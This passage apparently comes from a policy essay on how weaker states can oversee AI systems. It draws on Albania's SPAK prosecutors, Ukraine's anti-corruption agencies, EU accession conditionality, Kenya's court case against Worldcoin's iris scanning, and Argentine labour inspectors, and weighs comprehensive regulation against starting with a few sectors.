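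In 2025 SPAK investigated 30 current and former high-level officials and sent 18 of them to court, and 10 received final convictions. It has pursued both political camps, including the opposition leader Sali Berisha and the Socialist mayor of Tirana, Erion Veliaj, which is better evidence of equal treatment than the number of convictions. But confiscations for corruption offences in 2025 came to only about €100,000, according to the same European Commission report, so convicted officials may still keep much of what they took.

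SPAK's hardest test so far is the case of Belinda Balluku. Prosecutors charged Balluku, then deputy prime minister, in October 2025 with manipulating the tender for a €190 million tunnel project, according to International IDEA's *SPAK indicts Deputy PM Balluku over alleged tender equality violations* (2025). A special court suspended her, but Prime Minister Edi Rama challenged the suspension, and the Constitutional Court reinstated her pending a final ruling. In 2026 the governing majority refused to lift her parliamentary immunity, according to Albanian Daily News' *SPAK Sets to Seek Parliament’s Approval Again in Balluku Case* (2026). SPAK maintains that immunity blocks measures such as arrest but not an investigation, according to Delia-Kaci's *SPAK*.

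In November Tirana Times' *Former Deputy PM Balluku Faces Corruption and Money Laundering Trial* (2026) reported that Belinda Balluku's case was going to court. BalkanWeb's *Dërgoi për gjykim Belinda Ballukun dhe 27 të pandehurit e tjerë* adds that SPAK sent 27 other defendants to trial with her over ten tenders, which it says cost the state more than 5 billion lekë (about €50 million). No court has yet decided whether she is guilty. Her allies in parliament could prevent her arrest but could not order the prosecutors to drop the case.

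SPAK has had less effect on the offices around it. The College of Europe finds that SPAK is too small and specialised to have strengthened the wider prosecution system. Other authorities still refer few cases to it. Vetting also removed many judges, and the state has been slow to replace them. The General Appeal Court, for example, has 40 judges for 78 posts. An AI enclave would face similar limits. It could act against the systems it knew about but would depend on other offices to tell it about the rest.

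### Nine days in Ukraine

In Ukraine's enclave, the National Anti-Corruption Bureau (NABU) investigates senior officials, the Specialised Anti-Corruption Prosecutor's Office (SAPO) prosecutes them, and the High Anti-Corruption Court tries them. On 22 July 2025, 263 of parliament's 450 deputies voted for a law that put SAPO under the prosecutor general's control, as *Protests Erupt As Ukraine Tightens Control Over Anti-Corruption Agencies, Raising International Alarm* reports. President Volodymyr Zelensky signed it the same day. The human rights lawyer Volodymyr Yavorsky told Human Rights Watch (2025) that investigators would now need the prosecutor general's written permission to pursue high-ranking officials.

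Protests began that day in the largest cities, the first against the government since Russia's full-scale invasion. The EU warned that Ukraine could lose loans, and the International Monetary Fund warned that it might withhold $4.8 billion. On 31 July parliament reversed most of the law by 331 votes to none. *Ukraine* (2025), an analysis by the Polish research centre OSW, credits the reversal to both the protesters and the foreign lenders. Both acted in the same nine days, so nobody can say whether either would have succeeded alone.

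Ukraine's repair of the law protected its anti-corruption agencies better than the rest of the system. The prosecutor general can now take a case from NABU, the anti-corruption bureau, only in circumstances that OSW considers very unlikely. But the Kyiv Independent found that other prosecutors did not get back the independence they had lost under the law that had weakened NABU.

The anti-corruption bodies have since produced more results, but under heavier pressure. The High Anti-Corruption Court's verdicts rose from 77 in 2024 to 109 in 2025, according to ZMINA's *Ukrainian anti-corruption agencies face searches, surveillance and political pressure* (2026), which summarises a report by Ukrainian civil society groups. The average case took 405 days in 2025 and 689 in the first half of 2026. Law enforcement officers searched and detained NABU detectives, and someone used hidden devices to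 spy on the bureau's unit heads.

The two agencies name the Security Service of Ukraine as a main source of this pressure, according to *Zelensky says he holds no power over agencies pressuring Ukraine's anti-corruption institutions* (Denisova, 2026). SAPO's head said that the President's Office could stop the media attacks on the agencies "in two minutes". Zelensky replied that he supported the agencies but could not break the law to help them, because they were independent. The agencies also face threats from others in law enforcement. *Ukraine's unfinished fight to reform its law enforcement agencies* (Sukhov, 2026) describes a NABU investigation into law enforcement officials who allegedly protected organised crime. Parliament restored the agencies' formal independence in nine days, but a statute does little to stop other offices from using searches, surveillance and smear campaigns against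 them.

### What conditions from outside can do

The EU offers candidate countries membership if they adopt and apply its rules. In *Governance by Conditionality* (2004), Frank Schimmelfennig and Ulrich Sedelmeier argued that a government accepts this offer when it values the rewards more than what it would lose by complying. It must also believe that the EU will deliver the reward if it complies and withhold it if it doesn't.

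The bargain can fail. Suppose membership is worth 100 to a country's rulers. By complying, they gain 100 times the amount by which compliance raises their chance of joining.

| Situation | Chance of joining if they comply | If they do not | Gain | Cost | Do they comply? |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| The offer is credible | 80% | 20% | 60 | 40 | Yes |
| Membership is unlikely anyway | 25% | 5% | 20 | 40 | No |
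| The EU will probably admit them anyway | 80% | 70% | 10 | 40 | No |
| Honest enforcement could put them in prison | 80% | 20% | 60 | 150 | No |

In the last case, even a guaranteed reward would not be enough, because it would be worth at most 100. A government that expects to lose power if courts and regulators become independent may therefore prefer to stay outside the EU. Georgia's own government suspended accession, and European Newsroom now describes the country's progress as essentially frozen.

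Ukraine in July 2025 was closer to the first case, because it wanted EU membership and urgently needed foreign money. *Ukraine has still not restored EU trust* reports that Marta Kos, the EU's enlargement commissioner, said taking away the agencies' independence would have closed the path to membership.

But the EU also has reasons to be lenient, since it wants enlargement to succeed and Ukraine to withstand Russia. Sukhov's *EU calls for robust integrity safeguards amid concerns over reform backsliding* (2026) cites a civil society source who said the European Commission had agreed not to insist on a decisive role for international experts in choosing Supreme Court judges. That claim rests on one anonymous source, and Albania's case is better documented. The EU agreed that Albania had met interim benchmarks on the rule of law and related reforms, and The Brussels Times' *After meeting benchmarks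 for the EU's fundamentals cluster, what's next for Albania?* links this to hopes of finishing accession talks by 2027. Koha Jonë's *Balluku mbajti imunitetin, Komisioni Europian shfaq shqetësimin* (2026) reports that the Commission voiced concern about the rule of law and the Balluku case in November, after parliament had protected her for months.

The bargain also changes once a country joins the EU. Antoaneta Dimitrova asked in a 2010 article whether the rules that new members had adopted would remain "empty shells". A government may then repeal or ignore an imported rule, or the rule may become established because people and organisations in the country want it. Dimitrova expected the outcome to depend mainly on those people and organisations, since the EU had already given its largest reward, membership.

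Labour law provides some evidence that countries adopt rules without enforcing them. Gerda Falkner and Oliver Treib found in *Three Worlds of Compliance or Four?* (2008) that the Czech Republic, Hungary, Slovakia and Slovenia generally wrote the EU directives in the study into national law but often failed to enforce them. They called this pattern a "world of dead letters" and also placed two older EU members, Ireland and Italy, in it. Even an effective agency can lose its protection, as happened in Romania. The country's anti-corruption directorate won convictions of many senior politicians after Romania joined the EU in 2007, but the government had the directorate's chief prosecutor, Laura Codruța Kövesi, removed in 2018. The European Court of Human Rights later ruled that the removal had violated her rights, but she did not get the post back.

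Billions were at stake for Ukraine in July 2025, and the EU is unlikely to risk a country's finances on that scale over an idle AI regulator. But it could easily ask for better evidence of oversight. The Commission already counts how many senior officials SPAK investigates, sends to court and convicts. If it also asked candidate countries how many state AI systems their regulators had examined, changed and stopped, governments would find it harder to satisfy the Commission with a well-drafted law.

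### Kenya and the iris scans

Worldcoin is a digital identity project developed by Tools for Humanity, which Sam Altman of OpenAI co-founded. Its device, the Orb, scans people's irises to confirm that they are human and have not signed up before. In Kenya the project offered people cryptocurrency worth about 7,000 shillings ($50) for a scan. The following account comes from the High Court of Kenya's *Republic v Tools for Humanity Corporation (US) & 8 others* (2025), which draws on the data protection commissioner's evidence for the early dates.

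| Date | What happened |
|---|---|
| April 2022 | The commissioner's office asks the company for its legal basis for collecting data |
| June 2022 | The company submits an impact assessment; the office raises doubts and tells it to restrict processing for 60 days or until it shows a lawful basis |
| July 2022 | The company says it has stopped Orb sign-ups but will not block its app |
| 14 September 2022 | Its lawyers announce that it will go on processing sensitive data |
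| 15 September 2022 | The office registers the company's German branch for 24 months |
| April 2023 | The office registers the American company |
| May 2023 | The office orders both to stop collecting sensitive data |
| August 2023 | The government suspends Worldcoin, and five organisations go to court |
| September 2023 | The office cancels both registrations |
| May 2025 | The High Court rules against the company |

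The commissioner's office had asked good questions for more than a year without stopping the project. It registered the German branch a day after the company announced it would carry on. Registration dealt largely with documents such as proof of turnover, so one part of the office may have approved the paperwork while another disputed the legal basis. This looks more like poor coordination than protection. The High Court said the company's announcement defied the restriction, but the 60 days had run out in August, which made the order easier to evade.

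The government's intervention had a faster effect. IAPP reports that, less than 48 hours after the offer began, the government ordered Worldcoin to stop signing people up. It also reports that parliament opened an inquiry. JURIST's *Kenya High Court halts Worldcoin data processing amid privacy concerns* (2023) reports that the commissioner's office said paying people for scans "borders on inducement". Kenyan police closed a separate investigation in 2024, which left the lawsuit as the main threat to the company.

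Tools for Humanity argued that people had freely agreed to the scans, that it had submitted an impact assessment, and that the organisations had no right to sue because they had not been scanned themselves. It said they should have complained to the commissioner. But under Kenya's data protection law, only the people whose data is involved can complain. The judge, Roselyne Aburili, therefore held that the organisations had no other remedy to try first, and that the constitution let them sue in the public interest. The commissioner's office supported them on this point, although they had also named it as a respondent.

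The court found that the payments undermined consent and that the company had not carried out a proper impact assessment. It banned further collection on these terms and gave the companies seven days to erase the data under the commissioner's supervision. More than 300,000 people were affected, according to Techpoint Africa. The company and the commissioner's office have since confirmed the deletion, according to RegTech Africa's *Worldcoin deletes Kenyans’ biometric data after court ruling*. The Katiba Institute, which led the lawsuit, welcomed the deletion.

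This was substantive oversight, because a court changed what a well-funded company did with its system. The remedy still had gaps, since the orders included no damages and each side paid its own costs. The company had described its first phase to the commissioner as a field test or "machine learning phase". Erasing a scan does not undo what a model has already learned from it, but the orders concerned biometric data and did not mention software trained on it.

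Tools for Humanity in Kenya, like Meta in Nigeria, was a foreign company with no local political base. Kenya's courts have also ruled against the state, most clearly over the Huduma Namba identity scheme, which the government had introduced without an impact assessment. The government later launched a new scheme, Maisha Namba, and activists had to go back to court.

The right of organisations to sue may be the most useful part of the Kenyan model for other states. Chowdhury and Das point out that those most exposed to ungoverned AI, such as rural women and informal workers, are the least likely to invoke the protections they have. An organisation can sue on their behalf if it can pay lawyers for two years and the government lets it work, but it may still lose where ministers telephone judges to influence rulings.

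### Inspectors with allies

Argentine inspectors rarely had the protection that SPAK's prosecutors have. Many owed their jobs to politicians, and they were short of staff and vehicles. Yet Matthew Amengual found in *Politicized Enforcement in Argentina* (2016) that they enforced labour and environmental rules in some provinces and industries. Amengual attributes the differences in enforcement to inspectors' resources and their links with groups that wanted the rules enforced, such as unions and neighbourhood associations.

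| | Inspectors have resources | Inspectors lack resources |
|---|---|---|
| **Links with outside groups** | Officials and groups enforce together | Enforcement depends on the groups |
| **No such links** | Officials enforce on their own | Little or no enforcement |

A union can give a weak inspection office the information, transport and political support it lacks. It can tell an inspector which building site has no safety rails, lend a car to get there and protest if a politician tries to stop the visit. In this account, political pressure can make enforcement possible as well as obstruct it.

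The allies' help also makes enforcement uneven. Construction workers with a strong union may get regular inspections, while domestic workers without one get none, even if their employers treat them worse. Even an honest inspector may go where workers are organised rather than where the violations are worst.

John Braithwaite argued more broadly for alliances in *Responsive Regulation and Developing Economies* (2006). In the usual version of responsive regulation, an inspector starts with persuasion and moves on to warnings, fines and finally closure if a company does not cooperate. A poor state may be unable to carry out the later steps, so Braithwaite suggests that its regulator could instead increase the pressure by bringing in more partners.

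For instance, an AI regulator that could not afford a long case against a lender might first ask the lender to correct its credit model. If the lender refused, the regulator could bring in a consumer association to collect complaints, then the central bank, and then the lender's foreign investors. Braithwaite's article argues from examples more than it tests the approach. The approach works only if some of these partners can hurt the lender and want to.

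Allies can also capture the inspector. A union might send inspectors to employers who deal with a rival union, and a technology company might fund the group that reports its competitors. In a patronal system, the authorities may close independent groups and replace them with obedient ones. Ian Ayres and Braithwaite proposed a partial safeguard in *Responsive Regulation* (1992), which was to give public interest groups the same information as the regulator, a place in its negotiations with companies and the right to sue. If several groups compete for that place, an inspector depends less on any one of them. Random inspections, as in Gujarat, would also reveal serious violations in places where nobody had organised to complain.

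Delivery riders, benefit claimants and journalists are plausible allies for an AI regulator, but someone misidentified by a camera may never find out. The regulator's links with society are therefore likely to help most with AI systems whose effects people can see.

### Everything at once, or one problem first?

A comprehensive law gives courts and activists rules they can invoke, and it covers every sector before any patron can negotiate an exemption. Countries that want to join the EU will have to pass one anyway. The danger is premature load bearing, where institutions are given duties they can't yet carry out. Richer states have trouble with this too. Only eight of the EU's 27 members had formally designated their enforcement bodies by the AI Act's deadline in August 2025, according to Chowdhury and Das.

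They recommend starting with two or three sectors and one well-funded regulator with real authority. They also recommend that the state connect its databases and train civil servants before deploying AI. The invented authority from earlier had time to examine only 176 of 400 high-risk systems properly. If the law at first covered only the 100 systems used in welfare and policing, examining them would take 1,500 of its officials' 2,640 working days, leaving 1,140 for complaints, repeat tests and court cases.

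The choice of sectors then becomes the main political question. A government that wants to avoid trouble could start with agriculture and leave the police until later. A hostile parliament also has only one office to abolish if there is a single regulator, as in Georgia.

*Escaping Capability Traps through Problem Driven Iterative Adaptation*, by Matt Andrews, Lant Pritchett and Michael Woolcock (2013), advises reformers to begin with a problem that local people recognise, let officials experiment, learn quickly from the results, and involve enough people to make the solution last. In the invented welfare office, reformers would start with the 200 innocent claimants who lose their benefits each month, rather than with a sector or a model law. One branch might limit the number of flags per official, and another might telephone claimants before stopping payment. After a month, the ministry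 would compare how many people each branch had wrongly cut off, keep what worked and try again.

This approach suits a ministry that wants to solve the problem but does not know how. It is harder to use where the people in charge benefit from the harm. A police force that uses cameras to fine protesters may think the system works well, and its minister has no reason to authorise an experiment. Local successes may also fail to spread. In *Looking Like a State*, Pritchett and colleagues themselves observe that few small development projects have grown enough to change a whole system. Most of the evidence for their method comes from case studies, many by people who helped to develop or apply it.

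Critics of both gradual approaches can reply that people will be harmed before the state is ready. If the welfare ministry spent three years building capacity, the algorithm would wrongly flag 7,200 claims in the meantime. Chowdhury and Das accept the urgency and say that biased credit decisions, abusive deepfakes and unauthorised facial recognition are already doing damage.

Some protections need few inspectors because they put the burden of delay on the organisation using the system. For example, a rule could require the welfare ministry to continue every flagged payment until an official had reviewed the claim. The ministry would then keep paying the 800 fraudulent claims among each month's 1,000 flags until it hired enough reviewers. This would be expensive, but it would give the ministry a strong reason to hire them. Similarly, a law could forbid police to use facial recognition until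 a judge had authorised it.

These rules still depend on someone who can refuse permission and a way to find out who has acted without it. Kenya already required companies to register before processing personal data, but the commissioner's office registered Tools for Humanity while still disputing whether the company had a lawful basis for the scans.
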